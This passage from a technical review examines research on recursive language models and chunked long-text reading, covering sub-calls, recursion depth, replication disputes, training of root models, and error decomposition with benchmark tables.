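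Sub-calls raised the RLM's score on OOLONG from 36.0 to 56.0, but CodeAct's only from 38.0 to 40.0. CodeAct had the text in its context window rather than in a variable, so it would have had to copy the entries into its code before a sub-call could label them. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems also have different prompts, but it suggests that sub-calls help much more when code can access the text.

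When Bertsch and colleagues put the correct labels in the input, the scores of four models that read it directly rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. Most of the difficulty for a single call therefore comes from finding and counting the relevant entries, which code does perfectly. An RLM at depth 1 can use a model to label the entries and code to count them.

But in a replication at Apple, *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit from sub-calls. They ran RLMs without sub-calls (depth 0) and with them (depth 1) on three of the four tests. The table gives the change in score, in points, from depth 0 to depth 1.

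| Base model and test | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, every effect changes sign between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues had reported that Qwen3-Coder did best on CodeQA without sub-calls, scoring 66.0 compared with 56.0 with them. This was among the clearest results against recursion, but it did not replicate, and neither did the small gains for GPT-5. Differences of this size would be expected from small tests. CodeQA has 50 questions, so each is worth two points, and a score near 50 has a standard error of about seven points from chance alone.

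OOLONG is the only one of the three tests on which sub-calls helped every time. The size of the benefit is uncertain because GPT-5's score at depth 0 was 36.0 in one study and 50.5 in the other, while its scores at depth 1 were close, at 56.0 and 53.0. The 50 OOLONG questions here also probably share only two input texts, since Bertsch and colleagues wrote 25 questions for each text they generated. A root model that finds good keyword rules for one text may therefore do well on many questions at once.

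Differences between the prompts may have widened the gap that Zhang and colleagues measured between depth-1 and depth-0 runs. The depth-1 prompt contains several worked examples in which code splits the text and calls a model on each piece, while the depth-0 prompt has an example in which code searches for keywords. The depth-0 runs therefore lacked sub-calls and also used a prompt that demonstrated the weaker method.

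Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main source of an RLM's performance. They got larger gains by running the RLM eight times on each question. Their system keeps the runs that agree on the most common answer, then chooses among them based on the model's stated confidence and the brevity of its reasoning. On OOLONG with GPT-5, this raised the score from 53.0 to 65.5 with sub-calls and from 50.5 to 60.7 without, so sub-calls still helped on OOLONG even in the improved system. The comparison holds elapsed time constant, but eight runs use far more tokens.

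Keyword rules can also beat sub-calls. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, cite earlier results for GPT-5 on 199 synthetic OOLONG questions with inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. An RLM scored 64.4, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which used text patterns to sort the entries, scored 71.8. Lumer and colleagues then had GPT-5 write a script that started a full agent, with its own files and tools, for each entry or group of entries. This system averaged 81.4, but they did not measure its cost. Short inputs raised the average considerably, with scores between 87 and 100 at each length up to 64,000 tokens and between 53 and 80 at the longer ones. Lumer and colleagues had no Codex scores by length for comparison.

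On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the gain over a single call comes from keeping the text outside the window, and sub-calls have no consistent effect. On OOLONG, Zhang and colleagues found that the RLM clearly outperforms the base model only with sub-calls. In the replication, however, the session alone provides most of the improvement, raising the score from 44.0 to 50.5, and sub-calls bring it to 53.0.

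The best remaining evidence for sub-calls comes from OOLONG-Pairs, which Alizadeh and colleagues did not test. Sub-calls raised the score from 43.9 to 58.0 with GPT-5 and from 17.3 to 23.1 with Qwen3-Coder, but the benchmark has only 20 queries, so even this evidence is tentative. Most of GPT-5's gain, from 0.1 to 43.9, came without sub-calls. Some of that gain may come from returning the answer in a variable, because the answers can be lists of thousands of pairs. OpenCode with the text in a file scored only 4.8. But CodeAct reached 24.7 without an answer variable, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the variable separately.

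### Cost and the choice of model for sub-calls

In the GPT-5 runs, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the root model and GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls, which they chose to balance ability against cost. The gains at depth 1 therefore did not come from a stronger model reading the text. A stronger model for the sub-calls might have increased the gains, particularly on CodeQA, where a sub-call has to understand program code, but the main results include no runs with GPT-5 in both roles.

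The cheaper model also makes the costs hard to interpret. On OOLONG-Pairs, the RLM cost $0.33 per task with sub-calls and $0.69 without. This could mean that sub-calls saved the root model many extra steps, or that a cheaper model did more of the reading. On BrowseComp-Plus, sub-calls more than doubled the cost, from $0.44 to $0.99, and the RLM answered five more of the 150 questions correctly.

Costs varied widely from run to run. The average OOLONG run at depth 1 cost $0.43, with a standard deviation of $0.85. Across the tests, the median RLM run was cheaper than the median call to the base model, but a few runs in which the root model struggled to find an answer were far more expensive. Some runs also took a very long time, mainly because the program made sub-calls one after another. Running the sub-calls in parallel would fix this.

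RLMs help little on short inputs. In the experiments with inputs of different lengths, the RLM was consistently better than GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other open models, found that an RLM at depth 1 did worse than the plain model on simple retrieval. In principle, an RLM should do no worse than its base model on an input that fits in the context window, because the root model could pass the entire prompt to one call of the same model and return the reply. This works only if the root model does not split the input unnecessarily.

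## Deeper recursion and the choice of how to split

At recursion depth 2, a sub-call can be a complete RLM that has its own session, writes its own code and makes ordinary model calls. Depth 3 adds another level. The first version of the RLM paper stopped at depth 1. For the revised version, Zhang and colleagues gave the root model two functions, one that makes an ordinary model call and one that starts an RLM on a piece of the text. In the prompt, they recommend the ordinary call for simple jobs, such as summarizing a passage, and the RLM for a piece that itself needs splitting. A run that is allowed to reach depth 3 can therefore stay at depth 1.

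### Results at depths 2 and 3

| Root model and depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

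With GPT-5 as the root model, only OOLONG-Pairs improves clearly, rising 18 points from depth 1 to depth 3, while the average cost per task rises only from $0.33 to $0.39. The benchmark has only 20 queries, so 18 points equals fewer than four answer lists going from zero to a perfect score. It is also unclear what the extra levels do, since one level of sub-calls is enough to label the entries. A sub-RLM might produce better labels, for example by splitting its batch again, but then the OOLONG score should have risen by more than two points. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 already scored 91.3 at depth 1 and had little room to improve. On CodeQA, it gained two questions out of 50 and then lost four as depth increased.

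Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score falls by almost half at depth 2, but its BrowseComp-Plus score rises by more than 23 points.

Zhang and colleagues write that Qwen3-Coder does worse on average at higher depths, and they blame syntax errors. An ordinary sub-call only has to return text, but a sub-RLM has to write working code. If a model often writes broken code, each added level gives it more chances to fail. Their evidence is a count of depth-1 runs with at least one syntax error. Qwen3-Coder had far more of these than GPT-5, even among its correct runs, so it often recovered from the errors. Because the count covers only depth 1, it does not show what happened at deeper levels.

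The average that the paper sets out to explain, the mean of Qwen3-Coder's four scores, falls only slightly, from 43.0 at depth 1 to 41.8 at depth 2 and 41.5 at depth 3. On BrowseComp-Plus, the model answers 35 more of the 150 questions correctly at depth 2, which is far too many to be chance. The loss on OOLONG is less certain, because its 50 questions probably share two texts. If syntax errors alone determined the effect of depth, the BrowseComp-Plus score should have fallen too.

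Syntax errors may still explain part of the pattern, because a failed sub-call does more harm on some tasks than on others. On BrowseComp-Plus, if one sub-RLM crashes, the root model can try again, or another search may turn up the same documents. On OOLONG, a single failed batch can make the total wrong.

The possible benefit of sub-RLMs also varies by task. According to the GPT-5 prompt, an ordinary sub-call can read about 500,000 characters, a small fraction of a BrowseComp-Plus input. A sub-RLM can search a much larger share. An OOLONG batch fits easily into an ordinary call, so a sub-RLM adds little benefit and another chance of failure. The CodeQA results fit this explanation poorly. Its largest repositories should also favor sub-RLMs, but Qwen3-Coder answered six fewer questions at depth 3 than at depth 1. A better test would repair the syntax errors automatically and rerun the deeper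 systems.

### The reproduction with DeepSeek and Kimi

The independent reproduction *Think, But Don't Overthink* (March 2026) reached a more negative conclusion about deeper recursion. It tested two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, each as a plain model and as an RLM at depths 1 and 2. The tests were the first 20 questions of S-NIAH, the simple retrieval task, and the first 20 OOLONG questions with inputs of 1,024 to 65,536 tokens. Each system answered each question once.

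| Model and system | S-NIAH | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, plain | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, depth 1 | 85.0 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, depth 2 | 70.0 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, plain | 100.0 | 86.6 |
| Kimi K2, depth 1 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2, depth 2 | 90.0 | 55.0 |

The paper concludes that a second level of recursion makes models "overthink", but accuracy differs little between depths 1 and 2. At depth 2, DeepSeek lost three questions on S-NIAH and Kimi lost none. On OOLONG, DeepSeek lost the equivalent of fewer than two questions and Kimi lost one. Kimi lost more, over five OOLONG questions, when it used an RLM at all. Those inputs were short enough for the plain model to handle well.

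According to the paper's appendix, the plain DeepSeek model scored 0.0 because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, such as "Answer: number", even though it had found the answers. The jump to 42.1 is therefore not a gain in reasoning, as the paper claims. Formatting also hurt the RLMs. Kimi sometimes returned a line of Python that would print the answer instead of the answer itself.

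The increase in time is too large to dismiss as chance. DeepSeek averaged 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question as a plain model, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi's average reached 545.5 seconds at depth 2. Token use and cost rose steeply from the plain model to depth 1, but did not always rise from depth 1 to depth 2. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek's average fell from 25,200 tokens at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, which the paper attributes to runs that crashed early or got stuck in slow loops.

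Some of the time went into redundant sub-calls. In one OOLONG run at depth 2, DeepSeek had to decide which of two labels was more common. It kept making new calls to verify answers it had already extracted, wrote out the labeling step by step, and took 741.5 seconds to produce 11,715 tokens. In an S-NIAH run at the same depth, the question asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text. DeepSeek replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics and had nothing to do with the text. According to the paper, deep recursion caused the model to lose its connection to the input. A simpler possibility is that a sub-call received the question without the text, in which case the answer would be sensible.

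Three open models, including Qwen3-Coder, have scored lower on OOLONG at depth 2 than at depth 1, while GPT-5 has not. The reproduction did not include BrowseComp-Plus or OOLONG-Pairs, the two tests on which Zhang and colleagues found large gains from depth.

### What depth can add in principle

In theory, recursion needs many levels to reach its full power. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, studied an idealized model that can call itself on a subproblem in a fresh context and return only the answer to the calling context. They proved that if each context can hold on the order of S tokens, and this is enough for the input, the model can solve any problem that a conventional algorithm solves in 2^O(S) steps. A model that writes all its reasoning in one sequence would need a context about as long as the whole computation. Compaction can solve only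 problems that need no more than about S tokens of memory, and recursion with a fixed number of levels does no better.

One of the proofs turns the steps of a computation into recursive calls. It treats the computer's memory as a row of cells that changes at every step. To find what a cell contains after step t, a call makes further calls for the contents of the relevant cells after step t − 1, those calls do the same for step t − 2, and so on back to the input. Each context holds only the input, a step number and a cell number. For a computation of T steps, the two numbers take up about log T tokens. However, the calls may nest up to T levels deep, and unless the system stores earlier answers, it will repeat the same calls many times.

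The theorem gives no reason to expect much from a limit of two or three levels, because that limit is fixed. It does not rule out gains either, since an RLM can store results in variables, which the idealized model lacks. More importantly, the proof starts from a known algorithm, from which the subproblems follow mechanically. Yang and colleagues show that a suitable split always exists, but a model facing a new problem still has to find one.

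### Finding a split and carrying it out

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems made up of interdependent parts. The problems are hard because they require long reasoning rather than because their inputs are long. They ran the model alone and as an RLM at depth 1, both with and without hints on how to decompose the problems.

| System | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
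|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the RLM did far better than the plain model on logic and chess, probably because it could use code to try out possibilities and check moves. But it scored only 5.6 in mathematics, compared with 26.0 for the plain model, and 11.0 in computer science, compared with 40.4. If the root model had passed each mathematics problem whole to one call of GPT-5.2, it should have scored about 26.

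The hints instruct the root model to start by having a sub-call list the parts of the problem and their dependencies, copying each question word for word. The root model then sends out all the parts whose inputs are known, stores the answers, and continues with the parts that depend on them. It checks each answer before using it, for instance by having another call solve the same part from a reworded prompt. It must not do any mathematics itself, either in its reasoning or in code. Zhang and colleagues warn in the hints that attempts to solve these problems directly in the session score about 0%, which suggests why the mathematics runs without hints went wrong.

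With the hints, the same model with the same tools scored 32.0 in mathematics and 46.0 in computer science, so it could carry out a decomposition that it had not adopted by itself. The split was also easy to find, because the problems state their parts and a sub-call can copy them out. LongCoT-mini therefore shows that a model can fail to use a split that the problem states, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could invent one.

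The hints may also have helped in ways unrelated to the split, since they make the root model check answers and retry the parts that fail. They also seem to be based on experience with this benchmark, so a general instruction to decompose might help less.

Zhang and colleagues removed the details about sub-calls from the hints when they ran GPT-5.2 alone. With these hints, its overall score fell from 38.7 to 28.6, and its logic score from 53.6 to 19.1. On most of the benchmark, then, describing the procedure did not help a model that had to do everything in one context. In mathematics, however, GPT-5.2 alone scored 37.0 with hints, more than the RLM with the same kind of hints, so the plan helped and the separate calls brought no further gain.

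In a related experiment on OOLONG, Zhang and colleagues varied the worked examples in the prompt for GPT-5 and sorted the runs by the root model's first attempt at a split. Examples improved both the first attempt and the final score, even when they came from an unrelated task. The RLM often recovered from a bad first attempt, but runs that began with a good one did better overall. The first attempt may not explain all of that difference, because the examples may also have improved later steps.

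The root model also has to choose the size of the pieces. For a single simple task, Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands of sub-calls where GPT-5 made about ten. In one OOLONG run, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that used a separate call for every line. Zhang and colleagues had already warned it in its prompt that calls are expensive, which they did not need to do for GPT-5. In the same warning, they told it to aim for about 200,000 characters per call but also recommended splitting 1,000 lines into groups of five, which makes 200 calls.

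### Training a model to act as the root

Prompts and hints must be rewritten for each model, but training might make them unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues trained only the root model's behavior, reasoning that a general-purpose model can already answer sub-calls because they are ordinary requests. They ran Qwen3-Coder as an RLM on 750 tasks from LongBenchPro, a benchmark of long texts, and collected 2,250 runs. They discarded the runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072. Then they fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3-8B to produce each turn of these runs, given everything before it. The training took 48 hours of computing time on H100 chips.

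The resulting model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, beat the untrained Qwen3-8B on all four of the main tests when both ran as RLMs. The median gain was 28%, and the trained model was more than three times as fast. None of the training tasks came from these tests. But the gain is relative to a weak baseline. *Think, But Don't Overthink* quotes an OOLONG score of 24.0 for Qwen3-8B as an RLM, so a 28% gain on that score would be about seven points.

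It is hard to say how much of the gain came from better splitting. Before training, Zhang and colleagues used a program to correct Qwen3-Coder's mistakes in marking the final answer, and report that this made the trained model much better. So at least some of the improvement came from learning to operate the session. The training runs also came from Qwen3-Coder, which tends to make too many calls, and the filter removed only runs that failed completely.

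In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an RLM based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to correct answers. They trained it on MRCRv2, a test in which the model has to find and reproduce particular passages in a long text. The training inputs had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two target passages. After 150 training steps, the system had also improved on inputs of 512,000 to 1 million tokens with eight targets.

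This transfer is less surprising for an RLM than for a model that reads the whole text. The description that the root model receives can look much the same at 64,000 tokens and at a million, apart from the stated length. Code that searches for a passage also works at either length. The result would be more impressive on a task where the longer input required a different split.

### Learning from separate frames

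In September 2026, Yang, Li and colleagues, who had also done the theoretical work on depth, offered a more general explanation of why recursion might help a model beyond its training data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* calls each separate context a frame. When the model reaches a subproblem, it opens a new frame containing only that subproblem, solves it there, and returns only the answer to the previous frame. The frames form a stack, and the model sees only the top one. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), where all results keep only their last digit, the model works out in one frame that double(2) is 4 and in another that square(4) is 6, then adds 1 in the first frame to get 7.

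They compared this recursive model with a chain-of-thought model, which writes all its intermediate steps in one growing text. Both models learn from the same computations. The only difference is that the chain-of-thought model has every earlier step in its context, including the work inside finished subproblems.

If the test problems resemble the training problems, the difference should matter little. Suppose the correct rule takes k bits to describe and the learner picks the shortest rule that fits n random training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. A chain-of-thought model can work out which part of the text belongs to the current frame and apply the same rule to it. Describing this procedure takes at most Ck + C₀ bits, where C and C₀ are constants, so the bound grows by little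 more than a constant factor. In the experiments, the recursive model needed fewer examples, but the chain-of-thought model caught up.

Outside the training range, the preference for short rules can cause errors. The full text may contain a number that happened to equal the answer in every training example, and copying it is simpler than doing the calculation. Yang and colleagues prove that if such a shortcut is shorter than the shortest rule that uses only the frame, the model must fail on some familiar subproblem when it appears alone, even though the model answers the same subproblem correctly inside its training text.

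The experiments tested the idea on arithmetic expressions, using small models of about 10.65 million parameters trained from scratch. The training examples had written-out computations of at most 595 tokens. Both models were nearly perfect up to that length.

| Length, as a multiple of the training limit | Recursive model | Chain-of-thought model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
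| 1.5–2.0 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 3.0–5.0 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5.0 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Most answers are a single digit, so a score near 10 is little better than guessing. The recursive model also stayed accurate when the calls went deeper than in training, while the chain-of-thought model got steadily worse.

Yang and colleagues tested whether shortcuts cause such failures by planting shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, the answer in every training example equaled a number returned deep inside the computation, but in the test examples it did not. The chain-of-thought model gave the planted number 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time. The recursive model, which could not see the number from the frame where it had to answer, was right 87.3% of the time. Across six such experiments, the recursive model scored between 86.0 and 99.7, while the chain-of-thought model never scored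 above 14.7.

The guarantee for recursive models covers only subproblems whose frames appeared in training. Even frames that differ only in being longer can reduce accuracy. On the longest computations, accuracy rose from 76.4 to 85.0 when Yang and colleagues counted only expressions whose frames were no longer than those in training. Separate frames also help only if each subproblem contains everything needed to solve it. The recursive model could fail when a frame contained too little information to determine the answer or when it revealed the shortcut, and Yang and colleagues excluded both kinds of test.

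In these experiments, each function's definition determines how to split the problem, so the models never had to choose. For example, sum_of_squares(a, b) always becomes add(square(a), square(b)), and the training data include every call. The results are good evidence that separate contexts help a model carry out a known decomposition on longer problems, but they do not show that a model can learn to find a decomposition for a new kind of problem.

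*Recursive Agent Optimization* addresses that harder problem by using reinforcement learning to train one model to decide when to delegate, how to describe the subtasks and how to combine the results. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* notes that this work gives partial rewards to subagent runs but does not examine what makes the learned behavior carry over to new tasks.

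The rewards are difficult to get right because the model invents its own subtasks, which have no known answers. A wrong final answer also doesn't show whether the error came from the split, a subagent's work or the aggregation. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to write criteria for judging each subtask, as well as to split tasks and solve them. The model beat other recursive agents by an average of 5.38 points in one text-based environment and 13.14 in another. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to learning to write the criteria, which they say also made the model better at solving the subtasks.

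## What is lost when a long text is read in chunks

In the simplest systems, a program rather than a model cuts the text into chunks, all of equal length. A model call known as a worker reads each chunk, and a final call, the manager, turns the workers' notes into an answer. Because the cuts are fixed in advance, what is lost by splitting the text is easier to see.

### Workers in parallel and workers in a chain

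In the parallel form, all the workers read at the same time, and each receives only its own chunk and the question. Suppose the question is where a government report's author was born. Chunk 1 names the author as Maria Lind, and chunk 40 mentions that Lind was born in Turku. The worker with chunk 40 has no reason to report this, because its input does not identify Lind as the author. It could list every person and birthplace, but a note that kept every detail that might matter would be as long as the chunk.

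In *Chain of Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues at Google, 2024), the workers read in sequence instead. Each worker receives the question, its chunk and the previous worker's note, and writes a new note for the next. The manager sees only the last note. Under a worker prompt for this design, reprinted in *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents* (2026), each worker must write a summary that covers the earlier summary and the current text and includes evidence for answering the question. In the example, the first worker would note that Lind wrote the report, the next 38 would copy this, and the fortieth would add Turku.

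The table shows F1 scores for text-bison, a Google model with a context window of 8,000 tokens. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require linking several facts, and NarrativeQA questions are about whole books and film scripts.

| Design | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, with the text cut off at 8,000 tokens | 45.6 | 26.9 | 12.0 |
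| One call, with the passages most similar to the question | 51.9 | 33.8 | 14.2 |
| Parallel workers, majority vote | 43.0 | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| Parallel workers, notes to a manager | 50.6 | 29.4 | 17.0 |
| Chain of workers | 53.6 | 37.1 | 25.3 |

The chain beat the single call partly because it read text that the single call never received. The comparison is fairer for Gemini Ultra on HotpotQA, where the average text fits in the model's 32,000-token window. Gemini Ultra scored 45.1 in one call and 54.3 as a chain with 8,000-token chunks. Comparing the chain with the parallel workers is the closest test of whether passing notes helps, but each parallel worker also had to judge whether its chunk was useful before reporting on it, and so could discard evidence.

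Zhang, Sun and colleagues also report that the chain beat Claude 3 Opus reading up to 200,000 tokens at once. On NarrativeQA texts short enough for Opus to read in full, Opus scored 7.2 in a single call and the chain scored 24.4. But text-bison averaged 12.0 on this benchmark after seeing only a fraction of most texts, and Opus is unlikely to have understood a whole book less well than text-bison understood part of one. Opus may have written long answers, which F1 penalizes.

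Removing the manager lowered the MuSiQue score from 37.1 to 26.8, even though the manager receives only the last worker's note. The manager may help mainly by turning a summary into the short answer that the scoring rewards. Giving it all the workers' notes made results worse because the notes contradicted one another.

A chain's results also depend on the order of the chunks. If Lind's birthplace came in chunk 1 and her authorship in chunk 40, the first worker would have to record a detail with no apparent use, and 38 others would have to keep it. Reading the chunks from last to first lowered the MuSiQue score to 29.8. In another test, on HotpotQA, a system that could always pick the best of five runs would have scored 67.1 with the chunks in normal order and 75.7 with them in random orders, so the chain probably keeps the answers to some questions in one order and loses them in another.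 Most of these chains were short, and on seven of the nine benchmarks the average text needed fewer than three workers.

Each worker in a chain waits for the one before it, so the time grows with the number of chunks. *PARSER* (2026) avoids the wait by having all the workers read in parallel over several rounds. Every worker keeps the same chunk, and each round builds on the evidence from earlier rounds. Two rounds would answer the question about Lind, one to find her name and one to find her birthplace. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why some repetition like this is unavoidable. If the facts are divided among several agents and the answer takes k lookups, each depending on the last, the agents need on the order of k steps of communication in the worst case, and adding agents does not reduce this.

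### Three sources of error

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors of a parallel system into three kinds. Task noise arises because chunks depend on one another, as in the question about Lind. Model noise comes from the model that reads the text, which makes more errors as its input gets longer (context rot). Aggregator noise is the error the manager introduces when it merges the notes, even if the notes are perfect.

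The formal definitions compare the scores the system would get with better parts. A text x of length T is cut into n chunks, and S is the score of an answer, scaled so that 0 < S ≤ 1.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `y*` | The correct answer |
| `a*` | The best notes that workers could send in the required format, one for each chunk |
| `â` | The notes that the workers actually send |
| `h*` | The best available manager for the notes `a*` |
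| `h` | The manager that the system actually uses |

The system's answer is `h(â)`. Its score, as a fraction of the score of the correct answer, is the product of three ratios:

```text
ρ_task  = S(h*(a*)) / S(y*)        best notes, best manager
ρ_agg   = S(h(a*))  / S(h*(a*))    best notes, actual manager
ρ_model = S(h(â))   / S(h(a*))     actual notes, actual manager

ρ_sys   = S(h(â)) / S(y*) = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model
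```

Multiplying the ratios cancels the intermediate scores. Taking L = −log ρ for each ratio turns the product into a sum, L_sys = L_task + L_agg + L_model. Suppose the correct answer scores 1, the best manager with the best notes would score 0.9, the actual manager with the same notes would score 0.81, and the actual system scores 0.648. The ratios are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.105, 0.105 and 0.223, which add up to 0.434.

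A single reading of the whole text has no notes to merge, so all of its loss is model noise. Call this L_single. Chunking wins when

```text
L_task + L_agg + L_model < L_single
```

or, after moving one term across,

```text
L_single − L_model > L_task + L_agg
```

Reading a long text in short chunks helps only if the model noise it avoids exceeds the combined loss from cutting the text and merging the notes.

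This condition follows from the definitions, so no one can use it to decide in advance which texts to split. To predict this, Xu and colleagues assume that the loss from a single reading grows faster than linearly with the text's length T, while each chunk adds at most a fixed amount of loss. For instance, if a single reading has a loss of cT^α, with α greater than 1, and the chunked system has a loss of at most bT, then chunking has the lower loss at every length above (b/c)^(1/(α − 1)). A weaker model makes b larger and so raises this threshold, but on these assumptions, a weak model reading chunks still beats a strong model reading everything once the text is long enough.

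### A maximum, a count and a motive

Finding the largest number in a list has zero task noise because a worker needs nothing from the other chunks. Each worker sends the largest number in its own chunk, and the manager picks the largest of those.

A small change to the question can spoil this. *Plan, divide, and conquer* (2026), a summary of the research by Together AI, where several of the researchers work, discusses finding the second-smallest number. Suppose one chunk contains 3, 8 and 9 and another contains 5, 7 and 10. The answer is 5, but workers asked for the second-smallest number in their own chunks would send 8 and 7. If each sends its two smallest numbers instead, the manager gets 3, 8, 5 and 7 and can find the answer. Together AI describes the failure as aggregator noise. By the formal definitions, it is task noise if workers must report only the second-smallest number in each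 chunk, because no manager could recover 5 from 8 and 7. Task noise therefore depends on what the workers have to report as well as on the text.

Counting the complaints among the firm's 10,000 customer messages can also be divided among workers without loss, provided that each message makes sense alone. Errors matter more than they do for a maximum, where a worker can misread most of its numbers without changing the answer. If the firm wants to know how many different customers complained, workers have to send the manager names instead of counts so that it can remove duplicates, because they can't see which customers appear in other chunks.

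Judging whether a character's motive changes over a novel is much harder to split. Suppose a man visits his rich aunt every Sunday, and in chapter 3 he admits to a friend that he is after her money. By chapter 20 he has known for some time that she is bankrupt, and he still visits. The worker with chapter 20 gets only a scene of a man having tea with his aunt. The scene matters because of his original motive and his knowledge of the bankruptcy, which are both in earlier chapters. Without those chapters, the worker may leave the visit out of its note, and then the manager won't receive it.

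A chain could carry the confession forward to chapter 20. It would fail if only the last chapter revealed that the aunt had told him about the bankruptcy years earlier, because the workers would already have summarized the visits without that information. With further rounds of reading, as in *PARSER*, workers could return to those scenes, but a worker or manager would first have to identify them as possibly important.

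Workers' notes can also contradict one another even when all of them are accurate. For example, one chapter may show a man being greedy while another shows him as a devoted nephew. *LLM×MapReduce* treats such conflicts between chunks as a separate problem from dependence between chunks. It has workers return their information in a fixed structure to help with dependence, and calibrates their stated confidence so that conflicting answers can be weighed against each other. But calibration would not resolve the conflict about the nephew, since both workers would be right to be confident. The manager has to understand that one description replaced the other.

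### Tests at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues tested six tasks on texts of 128,000 tokens, split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. In the key-value task, the model has to find the value stored under a given key in a list of random pairs. In the number task, it has to find the Kth largest or smallest number. The other four tasks are answering open questions, answering multiple-choice questions, summarizing, and naming a character whose name is masked in a dialogue script. The workers and the manager always used the same model, while Qwen2.5 72B was the planner and rewrote the original prompt for them.

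The table gives scores from 0 to 1. The number in brackets is the best chunk size in thousands of tokens. Qwen2.5 72B has a context window of 32,000 tokens, so it could not read the whole text.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole text | GPT-4o mini, chunks | Llama 3.1 70B, whole text | Llama 3.1 70B, chunks | Qwen2.5 72B, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value | 0.60 | 1.00 (16) | 0.15 | 1.00 (16) | 1.00 (16) |
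| Number | 0.11 | 0.55 (4) | 0.09 | 0.57 (16) | 0.46 (2) |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 (32) | 0.56 | 0.63 (16) | 0.48 (8) |
| Multiple choice | 0.31 | 0.48 (8) | 0.23 | 0.46 (4) | 0.54 (8) |
| Summary | 0.13 | 0.15 (4) | 0.19 | 0.28 (8) | 0.29 (4) |
| Masked character | 0.19 | 0.18 (32) | 0.18 | 0.17 (64) | 0.15 (8) |

Weaker models beat a stronger one most clearly on the number task, where GPT-4o scored 0.33 on the whole list, below all three weaker models working on chunks. On the key-value task, GPT-4o scored 1.00 on the whole text, so the weaker models could at best match it. Together AI says that with the right chunk size, the weaker models also consistently outperform GPT-4o on the other tasks it shows.

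The result on the number task demonstrates model noise well, but it is a poor reason to choose the weaker model. On a list of 16,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 0.62 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.55, so GPT-4o would probably also have done better with the list split into chunks. In practice, anyone who needed the number would sort the list with code.

Picking the best of six or seven chunk sizes also makes chunking look better than it is. This hardly matters on the number task, because GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B did far better with every chunk size than with the whole text. On the open questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.56 when it read the whole text at once, and only one chunk size beat that. That size scored 0.63, but the score fell to 0.54 when the researchers let neighboring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens. They also tried choosing the chunk size by testing each size on a few documents. With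 five documents per size, they found the best size for this task, but with three they chose 2,000-token chunks, which scored 0.55, slightly worse than not splitting the text.

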